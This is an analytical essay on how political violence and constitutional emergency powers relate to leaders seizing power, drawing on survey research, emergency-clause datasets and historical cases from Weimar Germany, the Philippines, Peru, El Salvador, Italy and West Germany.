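The government is also an obvious target for blame, because preventing attacks is part of its job. In *Terrorism & Democracy in Burkina-Faso*, Zagré (2025) compared districts where jihadist attacks had succeeded with districts where they had failed. Whether an attack succeeds is partly luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Using six rounds of surveys from 2008 to 2022, Zagré estimated that a successful attack made people one percentage point more likely to support military rule and 0.91 points less likely to support democracy. The effects appeared after about a year and faded after about three.

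People near successful attacks also lost trust in the president and parliament, the opposite of a rally effect. Soldiers overthrew Burkina Faso's elected president in January 2022, saying he had failed to contain the insurgency. Eight months later, other soldiers overthrew the new military ruler and gave the same reason.

National support for military rule rose from 42 percent in 2012 to 70 percent in 2022. A one-point effect would explain little of that rise, but Zagré's method compares districts, so it would miss any effect that attacks had on the whole country at once.

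Attempts to direct the blame can also backfire. After jihadists bombed trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spain's government insisted that the Basque separatist group ETA was the main suspect, even as evidence pointed elsewhere. It lost the election three days after the attack. Anger over the Iraq war may also have contributed, so the bombing's exact effect is hard to judge.

### Political violence since 2024

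A gunman wounded Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, at a rally in July 2024. *Sympathy over Polarization* (2025), an analysis of social media posts, found that sentiment towards him improved afterwards by similar amounts in Republican, Democratic and swing states. The researchers interpreted this as sympathy, but sentiment had already been improving before the shooting, and people who post about politics are not typical voters.

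In September 2025 an assassin killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025) reports a survey from the following week. About 49 percent of Americans supported trading civil liberties for protection from political violence, 61 percent would disqualify candidates from the ballot for their speech, and 35 percent would shut down media companies that promote hostility.

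These figures are high, but they come from a single week and have no baseline, so they cannot show that the killing changed anyone's mind. The 49 percent figure is close to the 47 percent from January 2002, but the two surveys used different questions. The 2025 question was also general, so it may overstate support for particular powers.

Attitudes to violence have moved in both directions. Support for murdering political opponents fell from about 3 percent before Kirk's death to 1 percent after it, according to Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence*. By contrast, research described in Dolan (2026), *The “folk hero” narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats’ support for violence*, found that Mangione's arrest for the 2024 killing of a health insurance executive increased Democrats' support for violence against Republicans. The public's view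 of the victim and the attacker may affect these attitudes as much as the violence does.

### How much support a ruler needs

A ruler may not need majority support to take new powers if allies go along and opponents disagree about what to do. After Kirk's death, support for restricting civil liberties was strongest among "MAGA" Republicans, the committed supporters of the president who would have used the powers. This fits Davis and Silver's finding that people give up rights more readily to a government they trust. American voters punish hypothetical politicians who break democratic rules, but the effect is modest compared with that of other scandals.

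Blame for political violence can also keep a president's opponents from finding allies. In the Polarization Research Lab's survey, 73 percent of Democrats blamed Republicans for the violence and 50 percent of Republicans blamed Democrats. People who blame the other party for attacks may see a crackdown on it as self-defence.

Fear can weaken opposition without changing anyone's opinion. The lab found that 31 percent of Americans would avoid political expression because they feared violence. In Canada, half the public avoided activities such as posting opinions online or attending protests for the same reason, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Effets d’entraînement de l’assassinat de Charlie Kirk dans l’écosystème canadien de l’information* (2026). If both sides go quiet equally, the balance between them stays the same, but surveillance of the government's critics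 would silence one side more than the other.

Popularity still helps a ruler take emergency powers. Fujimori in Peru and Nayib Bukele in El Salvador both had broad public approval for their harsh measures, which made it riskier for other politicians to resist them. An unpopular ruler can face immediate opposition, as Yoon did when crowds gathered outside South Korea's parliament in 2024. But even an unpopular ruler may survive the first few days if the opposition hesitates, and by then it may be dangerous to protest.

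## How emergency law transfers power

In normal times, a ruler who orders soldiers to close a newspaper is usually breaking the law, which gives the soldiers a reason to refuse. Under a state of emergency, the same order may be legal. Declaring an emergency can therefore help a ruler take control even if the declaration wins no public support.

Most of the rules on emergency powers are in a constitution's emergency clause, which covers who may declare an emergency and what the government may then do. *State of Emergency*, by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, reports that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. In early May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, 99 countries were under a state of emergency at the same time.

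### The parts of an emergency clause

An emergency clause has to specify who declares an emergency, what can trigger one, which rights and institutions it suspends, how long it lasts and who can end it. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared 351 past and present constitutions on points like these in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of the same book.

By 2017, 81 percent of constitutions with an emergency clause let the head of state declare an emergency, up from 59 percent in 1950. Only 56 percent required anyone else to approve the declaration, and without that requirement a president can assume emergency powers alone.

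Requiring parliament to approve emergency powers is a safeguard only if parliament might refuse. The chapter classes Hungary's 2011 constitution, like West Germany's of 1949 and South Africa's of 1996, as one with a strong legislature. But Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament. On 30 March 2020 parliament passed a law that let him rule by decree with no fixed end date (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, *Pandemic Backsliding*, 2020). The law also made some reporting on COVID-19 punishable by up to five years in prison.

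The list of triggers matters because some emergencies are easier to invent than others. A leader can invent a threat to internal security more easily than an earthquake. In 2017, 39 percent of emergency clauses named internal security as a trigger and 26 percent named general danger, either of which could cover a strike or a protest march. A trigger that broad allows a leader to treat opposition itself as the emergency. In June 1975, India's government declared an emergency over "internal disturbance" after a court had annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament and her opponents had demanded that she resign. The government jailed many of those opponents. Gandhi lost power in 1977, and parliament later replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion".

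About 69 percent of constitutions let the government suspend rights during an emergency, almost the same share as in 1950. Governments can often ban gatherings and strikes, search homes without a warrant and use soldiers inside the country. *Freedom of Expression and Terror* cites a sample of 83 countries, 22 of which had constitutions that explicitly allowed censorship. These powers can all be useful in a real crisis, but a curfew meant to stop looters also keeps protesters at home. Censorship may be especially valuable to a ruler, because Davis and Silver found that many people changed their minds about a harsh measure once they heard an objection to it.

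Rulers gain more directly from the power to suspend institutions. Some have dissolved parliament to escape its oversight, and in 2017 only 15 percent of emergency clauses forbade dissolving it. Armenia's 1995 constitution ruled out votes of no confidence during an emergency, and other constitutions suspend all elections. There are good reasons to postpone an election during an invasion, but doing so also lets a leader who was about to lose stay in office. Some constitutions also protect officials from prosecution for what they do under martial law, which removes one of their reasons to disobey orders.

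A few restrictions work in the other direction. For example, some constitutions forbid amendments during an emergency. Turkey adopted its presidential system during an emergency in 2017, and such a rule would have made it wait until the emergency ended.

The ancient Romans limited emergency rule to six months. A deadline means that the leader needs a majority to continue the emergency, instead of opponents needing one to end it. About 36 percent of constitutions now set a time limit and require the legislature to approve any extension, up from 19 percent in 1979. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would require a larger majority for each successive renewal. But a legislature that always votes yes can keep an emergency going for decades, as Egypt's did under President Hosni Mubarak.

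Emergency powers are safer when someone other than the person using them can also end them. Courts can help, but they often act late or defer to the government. In 1866, a year after the American Civil War ended, the US Supreme Court ruled that the army could not try civilians where ordinary courts were open. In 1944, during the Second World War, it upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

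Bjørnskov and Voigt combined several of these features into an index from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that the executive can declare an emergency more easily or gains more power from doing so. Ghana's constitution scored 0.14 at independence in 1957 and 0.51 by 1969. Hungary's scored 0.71. Democracies and autocracies both averaged 0.31. Emergency clauses have become more favorable to the executive since 1950, even though constitutions have generally added checks on its power in normal times.

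The wording of a clause seems to have some effect in practice. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) examined 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries returned very quickly to their earlier level of civil liberties. Countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power took longer, and some may never have fully returned.

### Schmitt's objection

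The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, thought that legal limits of this kind overlooked the question of who decides. He began his book *Political Theology* (1922) by claiming that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. By an exception he meant a danger so extreme that no law could describe it in advance. A legal rule cannot decide whether such a danger exists or what to do about it, so somebody has to. On this view, whoever decides is above the law, because they can suspend it.

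Schmitt was writing under Germany's Weimar constitution, whose Article 48 gave the president broad emergency powers. *Rule of Law in Times of Crisis* (2020) notes that interest in his ideas revived after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

He was right that someone must judge whether events match a constitution's list of emergency triggers, however precise the list is. Constitutionalists answer that this judgment can be divided among several institutions. A president can declare an emergency, parliament can refuse to renew it, and a court can strike down particular measures or punish officials later. The drafters of a constitution can specify who decides and for how long without predicting the danger.

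Constitutionalists also argue that emergencies will happen whether or not the law provides for them. Democracy Reporting International's *Covid-19 and States of Emergency in Europe* argues that a justified, formally declared emergency is better than severe restrictions without a declaration. The declaration makes clear that normal rules are not in force, although a leader can still abuse it.

A leader with the army's support can ignore parliament and the courts, as a defender of Schmitt could point out, but that power depends on soldiers' obedience, which declaring an exception does not guarantee. South Korea's president declared one in 2024 and withdrew it within hours, after parliament had voted against him. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found signs that constitutional limits affected even governments that had come to power in military coups.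 Schmitt's claim therefore seems to describe a breakdown of constitutional government better than it describes most emergencies.

### Do emergencies damage democracy?

Lührmann and Rooney's study of democratic erosion is the main attempt to measure this. It uses ratings of countries' institutions that the V-Dem Institute in Sweden collects from more than 3,000 experts. Their Good Authority article, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), describes the method. They compared 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down with records of declared emergencies. They also accounted for other influences on democracy, such as economic development and inequality.

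*When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney's first draft, found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They raised this to 75 percent in the 2020 version. Both drew on sixty democracies over the same years, so the change presumably came from revisions to the data or the statistical method. The exact figure therefore probably deserves little weight.

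They also found that 86 percent of democracies that declined significantly during an emergency eventually collapsed, but most democracies that begin a serious decline eventually collapse, with or without an emergency.

Lührmann and Rooney argued that emergencies suit modern autocrats, who want to look democratic and avoid sudden moves that might provoke a mass uprising. An emergency gives them more power and a respectable reason for having it. Even if the opposition then wins an election, the new leaders may be slow to give up powers that help them govern.

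The 2019 draft called emergencies both a symptom of democratic decline and something that speeds it up. But they could be only a symptom, since leaders who want more power are quicker to declare them.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong an association this alone could produce. Suppose ambitious leaders govern for 200 of 1,000 country-years and declare emergencies more often than other leaders do. Each year, democracy has a 15 percent chance of eroding under an ambitious leader and a 2.5 percent chance under any other leader, whether or not there is an emergency.

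| Leader | Years under an emergency | Of these, years with erosion | Years without an emergency | Of these, years with erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 60 | 9 | 140 | 21 |
| Other | 80 | 2 | 720 | 18 |
| All | 140 | 11 (7.9 percent) | 860 | 39 (4.5 percent) |

In this example, erosion appears about 73 percent more likely under an emergency, close to Lührmann and Rooney's result, even though emergencies do no harm. Controlling for wealth and inequality would not fix the problem, because those controls do not measure what a leader intends. Researchers can also mistake the effects of a crisis for those of an emergency, since an insurgency might both weaken democracy and lead to an emergency.

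The 75 percent figure cannot separate the effect of emergency powers from the effect of the people who seek them. An ambitious leader may still do much more damage with those powers than without them.

Comparing emergencies with different causes helps a little, because a government can provoke a riot or exaggerate a threat but cannot bring about an earthquake. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* found that in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over man-made domestic events but not with those declared after natural disasters.

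Peltz's result suggests that emergency powers are most dangerous when a government has opponents to use them against, which would make emergencies that follow political violence especially risky. If the powers were enough to damage democracy by themselves, emergencies declared after disasters should have done some damage too. However, governments may not have used the same powers in both cases, since they usually respond to a flood with evacuations and to unrest with arrests.

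In weaker political systems, leaders can use natural disasters to expand their power. Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930, shortly before a hurricane struck. *State of Emergency* describes how he used the hurricane as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, which helped him establish a dictatorship that lasted for decades.

Peltz also found less abuse in countries with an independent high court, opposition parties able to investigate the government, and certain kinds of emergency clause. This supports the constitutionalists, though countries with strong courts may also be the ones that rarely elect leaders who want to abuse their powers.

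The evidence on terrorism is mixed about how much the law matters. An earlier study of 79 countries by Bjørnskov and Voigt linked terrorist attacks to emergency declarations. Their *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (2022) found that governments declared emergencies more often where the constitution made this politically easier. Governments with more discretion in emergencies were also more likely to increase repression after terrorist attacks. This suggests that the wording of emergency clauses can affect even largely autocratic governments.

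But *Much Ado about Nothing?* (2025), a study of counter-terrorism laws, found that governments responded mainly to the attacks. Neither legislation nor constitutional constraints seemed to drive the response. A well-designed clause may therefore do less to restrain a frightened government than the earlier results suggest.

### Self-coups with and without emergencies

Records of self-coups start with leaders who tried to seize power and show how they did it. Chin and Wright count 46 attempts by elected leaders, only about a quarter of which involved an emergency declaration. Attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections were much more common. Over half targeted the courts or the legislature, and about 40 percent aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office.

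More than four in five of these attempts succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. A sitting leader has a large advantage because he or she already commands the army and police. But leaders presumably try only when they expect to win, so the average president could not count on an 80 percent chance of success. Chin and Wright found that most failures happened when military and party elites deserted the leader.

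Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, drawing on eight international datasets and new research. His total is higher than the figure of 46 partly because that figure covers only leaders who won democratic elections, while he includes any sitting national leader. He counts an event as a self-coup if it was sudden and illegal and the leader was directly involved. He puts slower, partly legal ways of accumulating power in a separate category, though the two overlap.

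Zhu (2024) instead counts "autocoups", in which leaders manipulate institutions to stay in office longer. Evo Morales' successful evasion of Bolivia's presidential term limits in 2017 might qualify, but Chin and Wright exclude it because a court approved the change. Researchers can therefore agree on what a leader did but disagree about whether it was a self-coup.

Leaders can also gain power without declaring an emergency, through ordinary decrees, counter-terrorism laws or statutes such as the Insurrection Act in the United States. Tracking only declarations would therefore miss many of these cases. In India, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, the many orders that the president issued on behalf of Narendra Modi's government amounted to undeclared rule by decree. *State of Emergency* similarly found that executive decrees could substitute for emergency declarations during the pandemic.

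### How many emergencies end in a seizure of power?

No published dataset seems to give this figure directly. The closest figure is the share of emergencies that broke the country's own rules, which was 13 percent. Bjørnskov and colleagues counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its emergency powers or kept it going beyond the legal limit. A government could do any of these through carelessness or haste.

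The pandemic shows that breaking emergency rules is a poor measure of a seizure of power. In the earlier data, autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own emergency rules. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) reports that this pattern reversed during the pandemic, and that governments in countries with better rule of law were more likely to act unlawfully. This may be because independent courts and lawyers in these countries were more likely to expose violations. Many of the governments that broke the rules had no evident plan to stay in power illegally.

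A quarter of Chin and Wright's 46 self-coup attempts is about 12, or between 1 and 2 percent of the 853 emergencies that Bjørnskov and colleagues collected. The two datasets cover different periods and kinds of government, so this is only a rough indication of scale. It is probably too low as a measure of seizures in general, because it leaves out unelected leaders and those who, like Erdoğan, used an emergency lawfully but went far beyond what the crisis required.

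The pandemic also suggests that few emergencies lead to self-coups. At least 125 national governments declared emergencies over COVID-19. In April 2020 Lührmann and colleagues judged that 48 countries faced a high risk of democratic decline, 34 a medium risk and 47 a low one. But Chin and Wright's figures imply that elected leaders attempted only about 15 self-coups in the decade to 2024, and many of those were unrelated to the virus. Some governments seriously damaged democracy during the pandemic without attempting a self-coup, so the figures are better evidence about sudden seizures of power than about gradual ones.

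Emergencies that follow political violence are probably riskier than the average emergency, since Peltz found that only man-made crises were associated with democratic decline. Even if they led to self-coup attempts five times as often as the rough estimate suggests, more than 90 percent would end without one.

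## Historical cases in which similar violence ended differently

Most emergencies do not lead to a seizure of power, and the scale of the violence poorly predicts which ones will. In 1933 an arson attack on the German parliament building killed nobody, yet Germany was close to a dictatorship within a month. In 1978 left-wing militants kidnapped and murdered a former Italian prime minister, but Italy remained a democracy.

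### Germany, 1933

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let Germany's president take emergency measures if public order was in serious danger. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including free speech and personal liberty. The Reichstag, the main house of parliament, could vote to cancel his measures, but he could respond by dissolving it.

President Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat, used Article 48 more than a hundred times between 1919 and 1925, against revolts from left and right and during the hyperinflation of 1923. On the night of Adolf Hitler's failed coup in Munich in November 1923, Ebert gave executive power throughout the country to a general, Hans von Seeckt, who returned it a few months later.

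Ebert's successor, Paul von Hindenburg, also used Article 48, in his case to govern without a majority in parliament. When the Reichstag cancelled one of his decrees in July 1930, he dissolved the Reichstag and soon issued a similar decree. In 1932 he issued about 60 emergency decrees, while the Reichstag passed only five laws. That July the chancellor, Franz von Papen, used Article 48 to remove the elected government of Prussia, where about three-fifths of Germans lived. This put the Prussian police under national control.

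Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, leading a coalition cabinet with only two other Nazis. One of them, Hermann Göring, took charge of the Prussian police. On 22 February he enrolled some 50,000 stormtroopers and other nationalists as auxiliary officers.

Five days later someone set fire to the Reichstag. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a young Dutch communist, at the scene, and the government claimed the fire was the signal for a Communist uprising. No convincing evidence of such a plan has emerged, and the court that sentenced van der Lubbe to death acquitted the four Communists on trial with him. Many historians believe he acted alone. Others, such as Benjamin Carter Hett, doubt that one man could have started such a large fire so quickly, and suspect Nazi stormtroopers.

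The day after the fire, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48. It suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, the privacy of letters and phone calls, and protection against arbitrary arrest and searches. It also let the national government take over the states, and it had no end date. Police and the new auxiliaries arrested thousands of Communists before the election on 5 March. Even so, the Nazis won only 43.9 percent of the vote and needed their nationalist allies for a majority.

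On 23 March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was 444 to 94. The 109 absent deputies included all 81 Communists, who were in custody, in hiding or abroad. Their absence did not decide the result, because the bill needed a two-thirds majority and 444 is more than two-thirds of all 647 deputies. The Catholic Centre Party's support mattered more, though stormtroopers in and around the building gave its deputies good reason to be afraid.

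Hindenburg could have refused to sign the Reichstag Fire Decree, and he could have dismissed Hitler until his own death in August 1934. The army would probably have obeyed him, but its commanders were happy for Hitler to crush the left. The decree and the Enabling Act both lasted until the Nazi regime fell in 1945. The fire probably sped up the takeover rather than making it possible, since Hitler's cabinet had discussed an enabling act in its first days and Göring had already brought stormtroopers into the police.

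### The Philippines, 1972

The Philippine constitution of 1935 let President Ferdinand Marcos declare martial law during an invasion, insurrection or rebellion, or when there was imminent danger of one. It required no vote in Congress and set no time limit. It also barred Marcos from a third consecutive term, so he was due to leave office at the end of 1973.

In August 1971, grenades killed nine people at an opposition rally in Manila's Plaza Miranda. President Ferdinand Marcos then suspended the right to challenge a detention in court, and restored it several months later. Many Filipinos blamed Marcos for the attack. Some former Communists later said that their party's leader, José María Sison, had ordered it, which he denied. By 1972, Communist guerrillas were active on the main island, conflict between Muslims and Christians was spreading in the south, and a series of small bombs had gone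 off around Manila.

On the evening of 22 September 1972, gunmen reportedly fired on the car of the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, who escaped unhurt. Marcos cited the ambush as a reason for martial law, which he announced the next day. Enrile called the attack a fake in 1986, when he was breaking with Marcos, but insisted in his 2012 memoir that it was real. He had political reasons for both statements, so neither settles the matter. But the ambush cannot have persuaded Marcos to declare martial law, since he later claimed to have signed the proclamation on 21 September, the day before the attack.

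Soldiers and the Constabulary, a national police force within the military, began arresting people on prepared lists before the announcement. One of the first was Senator Benigno Aquino, a likely candidate in the 1973 presidential election. The government closed newspapers and broadcasters that night and kept Congress from meeting again.

After that, only the Supreme Court and the army could stop Marcos. In January 1973 he had "citizens' assemblies" approve a new constitution, often by a show of hands. Most of the court's judges agreed that this was not a valid way to ratify it, but in March a majority declined to block it. The army stayed loyal for much longer, and Marcos rewarded it with money, promotions and a larger role in government.

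Marcos formally ended martial law in January 1981 but kept most of his powers. In February 1986, after a fraudulent election, Enrile and the general Fidel Ramos led a military revolt, and huge crowds blocked the tanks that Marcos sent against them. Marcos fled the country three days after the revolt began, more than 13 years after he proclaimed martial law.

### Peru, 1992

Alberto Fujimori had no legal route like those Hitler and Marcos used. Peru's constitution let a president dissolve the lower house of Congress only after it had brought down three cabinets, which it had not done. On 5 April 1992 he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts anyway. A decree the next day set up an "emergency" government that he led.

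The Shining Path had been fighting the Peruvian state since 1980 in a war that had killed tens of thousands of people, and the group was also setting off car bombs in Lima. Fujimori argued that Congress and corrupt judges were preventing an effective response. He also had reason to dislike Congress because his party held fewer than a fifth of the seats in its lower house.

The commanders of the armed forces and police publicly endorsed Fujimori, and soldiers with tanks kept legislators out of their building. Some legislators met elsewhere and swore in the vice president, Máximo San Román, as president, but he had no troops. In November a retired general tried to overthrow Fujimori and restore the constitution, but loyal forces arrested the conspirators.

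Most of the public supported Fujimori, whose approval in Lima polls rose from a little over half before the self-coup to about 80 percent afterwards. Foreign governments objected, and several suspended aid. Under pressure from them, he agreed to hold an election for a new congress that would write a constitution. His allies won 44 of its 80 seats in November 1992, in a vote that one of the main opposition parties boycotted. The new constitution let presidents serve two terms in a row, and Fujimori won a second term in 1995.

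Fujimori's best-known success against the Shining Path raises doubts about whether he needed the self-coup. In September 1992 a small police intelligence unit captured the group's leader, Abimael Guzmán, in a house in Lima. The unit had existed since 1990, before the self-coup, and found him through patient surveillance that included searching the household's rubbish. None of that depended on closing Congress, although many Peruvians credited Fujimori's harsher rule.

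Peru had no legislature for almost nine months. Fujimori stayed in power until November 2000, when he fled to Japan after a video showed his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribing a congressman.

In December 2022, thirty years after Fujimori's self-coup, Peruvian president Pedro Castillo attempted his own. Facing an impeachment vote, he announced that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. The army and police refused to support him, Congress removed him, and police arrested him the same day. Besides lacking the army's support, Castillo was much less popular than Fujimori had been and had no insurgency to cite as justification.

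### El Salvador since 2022

Nayib Bukele removed some of the main checks on his power before his state of emergency began. *From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo, 2025) describes how the Legislative Assembly dismissed all the judges of the Constitutional Chamber, El Salvador's highest court on constitutional questions, on 1 May 2021. It appointed replacements the same day without following the constitution's selection procedure. In September 2021 the new judges ruled that a sitting president could run for immediate re-election, although six provisions of the constitution forbade it.

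Six months later, in March 2022, gangs killed 62 people in a single day, according to AP (2026), and more than 80 over a weekend. El Diario NY's *Nayib Bukele reporta más de 1,000 días sin homicidios* (2025) notes that journalists' investigations attributed the killings to the collapse of a secret pact between the gangs and the government. Bukele's government has denied making such a deal. If the journalists are right, the gangs were killing people to pressure the state, which would make the killings political violence and not just ordinary crime.

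The assembly approved a state of emergency on 27 March 2022. AP reports that the emergency suspended detainees' rights to a lawyer and to know why they were being held, and let the authorities intercept communications without a warrant. The authorities could also hold people for 15 days without a hearing, up from three. A separate change to the criminal code made gang membership punishable by 20 to 40 years in prison.

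The constitution limits each extension to 30 days, but this has restrained the government very little. The assembly approved the 56th extension in October 2026 by 57 votes to one, according to Infobae's *Con más de 10,000 pandilleros condenados, El Salvador extiende por 56.ª vez* (2026). Police and soldiers were still patrolling together in search of suspects. In November the assembly extended the emergency again, to at least 26 December.

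By then the authorities had detained more than 93,694 people, according to the decree described in Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026). That is about 1.5 percent of the population. The decree put convictions at more than 12,500, but the attorney general had given a total of 10,561 in October, including convictions since May 2021. By either count, fewer than one in seven detainees has been convicted.

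Bukele has said that 8,000 innocent people have been released, about 9 percent of the 91,300 arrests AP reported. The share of mistaken arrests could be much higher, because most detainees have not yet had a verdict. Amnesty International (2026) found that many arrests took place without a warrant or prior investigation. Diario Co Latino's *Nuevas Ideas prórroga régimen de excepción un mes más* (2026) reports that Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, a Salvadoran legal aid group, counts at least 580 deaths in state custody.

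Murders in El Salvador fell from 6,656 in 2015 to 82 in 2025, according to the official figures in KIRO 7's *El Salvador’s ruling party clears the way for Bukele’s 3rd term*. The emergency cannot explain all of this drop, since the annual total had already fallen to about 1,150 in 2021. Most Salvadorans nonetheless credit Bukele's security policies, and he won re-election in 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote.

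The assembly formally ended term limits on 31 July 2025. In under four hours, Olmedo writes, it approved and ratified amendments that allow indefinite re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six and abolish the second round of presidential elections. The vote was 57 to three. The constitution still prohibited changes to its rules on presidential succession, but no independent court remained to enforce the prohibition.

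Bukele registered in November 2026 to run for a third consecutive term in the election on 28 February 2027. Polls cited in Veja's *Bukele busca 3º mandato após mudar regra que limitava reeleição* (2026) gave him between 55 and 70 percent of the vote, with every opponent below 10 percent. AP's *Nayib Bukele inscribe candidatura para tercer mandato presidencial* put his approval at about 90 percent. These numbers may be somewhat inflated, because 57.9 percent of Salvadorans in a survey that Olmedo cites thought they were somewhat or very likely to suffer consequences for criticising the president or government.

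The emergency helped make Bukele popular, and his popularity made it easier to abolish term limits. But he had gained control of the assembly and the court before the killings, so he might have stayed in office even if the killings had not happened.

### Italy and the murder of Aldo Moro

Italy suffered more than a decade of bombings, shootings and kidnappings from the late 1960s. A bomb in a Milan bank in December 1969 killed 17 people. The police first blamed anarchists, but courts later attributed the attack to neo-fascists and convicted intelligence officers of obstructing the investigation. Many Italians suspected a "strategy of tension", in which the far right and its allies in the security services used terror to build support for authoritarian rule.

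On 16 March 1978 the Red Brigades, a far-left group, ambushed Aldo Moro's car in Rome, killed his five bodyguards and took him hostage. Moro was president of the Christian Democrats, Italy's largest party, and had helped arrange for the Communists to support the government in parliament. The government refused to exchange prisoners for him, and on 9 May police found his body in the back of a car.

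Italy's constitution has no general emergency clause for internal unrest. A government can issue a decree with the force of law, but it lapses after 60 days unless parliament approves it. So Italy responded mainly with harsher criminal laws:

- The Reale law of 1975 gave police more freedom to shoot and to search people without a warrant.
- A decree issued five days after Moro's kidnapping let police question suspects without a lawyer in urgent cases. It also made phone-tapping easier and required property owners to tell the police about new tenants.
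- A decree of December 1979 let police briefly detain people whom they suspected of preparing terrorist crimes, and offered shorter sentences to terrorists who cooperated.

The police and the Carabinieri, a military police force, enforced these laws under judges' supervision. A special unit under the Carabinieri general Carlo Alberto Dalla Chiesa caught many Red Brigades members, and confessions led to many more arrests after 1980. There were serious abuses. Some suspects spent years in jail awaiting trial, and an Italian court accepted decades later that police had tortured a man named Enrico Triaca in May 1978.

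Voters supported the tougher approach in two referendums. In June 1978, a month after Moro's death, about 76 percent voted to keep the Reale law. In 1981, about 85 percent voted to keep the law that grew out of the 1979 decree.

Prime Minister Giulio Andreotti could not easily have turned this support into personal power. His party had no majority, he depended on Communist votes, and his government fell in January 1979. But other Italians wanted authoritarian rule. In December 1970 Junio Valerio Borghese, a former fascist commander, began a coup and called it off the same night. In 1981 magistrates found the membership list of a secret Masonic lodge, Propaganda Due, which included the heads of the intelligence services. Italian democracy may have survived partly because its would-be authoritarians failed to win over the government or most of the army.

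### West Germany, 1977

The Red Army Faction, a small far-left group, killed the federal prosecutor general, Siegfried Buback, in April 1977 and the banker Jürgen Ponto in July. On 5 September its members kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the employers' federation, and killed the four men travelling with him. The kidnappers demanded the release of imprisoned comrades. In October Palestinian militants hijacked a Lufthansa airliner in support of the same demand and shot its captain.

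Chancellor Helmut Schmidt refused to release the prisoners. Shortly after midnight on 18 October, German time, West German commandos freed the hostages at Mogadishu airport in Somalia. Later that morning, guards at Stammheim prison found three of the group's leaders dead or dying. Official investigations concluded that the three had killed themselves, though some sympathisers have never accepted this. The kidnappers then murdered Schleyer.

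Amendments to West Germany's constitution in 1968 allowed the national government to take command of state police forces, and in extreme cases to use the army, against a threat to the democratic order. Schmidt did not invoke these emergency powers, but for six weeks he made the main decisions in crisis committees that the constitution did not mention. The committees included opposition leaders, and the press largely agreed to the government's request not to report on the search.

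The authorities also cut off dozens of prisoners from one another and from their lawyers, at first without a specific law allowing it. At the end of September, the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the Contact Ban Act, which permits such isolation for up to 30 days at a time and requires a court to confirm it within two weeks. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law in 1978.

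Parliament had already passed other exceptional laws. In 1974 it allowed courts to exclude defence lawyers suspected of helping their clients commit crimes, and in 1976 it made founding or joining a terrorist organisation a separate offence. In February 1978 it voted by a majority of one to give police wider powers to search whole apartment buildings and set up checkpoints. The opposition voted against that bill largely because it wanted harsher measures.

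The police were also early users of computerised surveillance. In 1979 they checked the records of Frankfurt electricity customers who paid in cash against other official registers to find people living under false names. The search led them to Red Army Faction member Rolf Heissler. But the police had earlier failed to save Schleyer even though, within days of his abduction, a local officer had reported the apartment where the kidnappers were holding him. The report got lost between police offices.

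The Contact Ban Act and the offence of belonging to a terrorist organisation are still in force, so even the countries that avoided a seizure of power kept some of their exceptional laws. Schmidt lost office in October 1982, when the Bundestag voted to replace him.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Leader's position in parliament | Army and police | Signs that the leader already wanted more power | Courts | Public opinion |
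|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | Majority only with allies | Nazis ran the Prussian police; army stood aside | Strong | Did not stop the decree | 43.9 percent voted Nazi |
| Philippines, 1972 | Majority, but Marcos closed Congress | Obeyed Marcos | Strong | Gave way | Hard to judge under censorship |
| Peru, 1992 | Small minority; Fujimori closed Congress | Backed Fujimori | Fairly strong | Fujimori purged them | About 80 percent approval in Lima |
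| El Salvador, 2022 | Large majority | Obeyed Bukele | Strong | Allies replaced the top judges in 2021 | About 90 percent approval in 2026 |
| Italy, 1978 | No majority | Mostly obeyed the government | None known for Andreotti | Independent | Voters kept the harsh laws |
| West Germany, 1977 | Narrow coalition majority | Obeyed the government | None known for Schmidt | Independent | Broad support for a hard line |

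Neither public approval nor party control of parliament distinguishes the two groups. Italians and West Germans supported tough measures, as Peruvians and Salvadorans did, but Italian and West German leaders did not use that support to stay in office. Bukele had a large majority in parliament and Fujimori had almost no support in Congress, yet both gained far more power.

Loyal soldiers and police were necessary in all four seizures, and Castillo's attempt in 2022 failed without their support. But the security forces mostly obeyed the elected governments in Italy and West Germany too, so their loyalty alone does not lead a leader to attempt a seizure.

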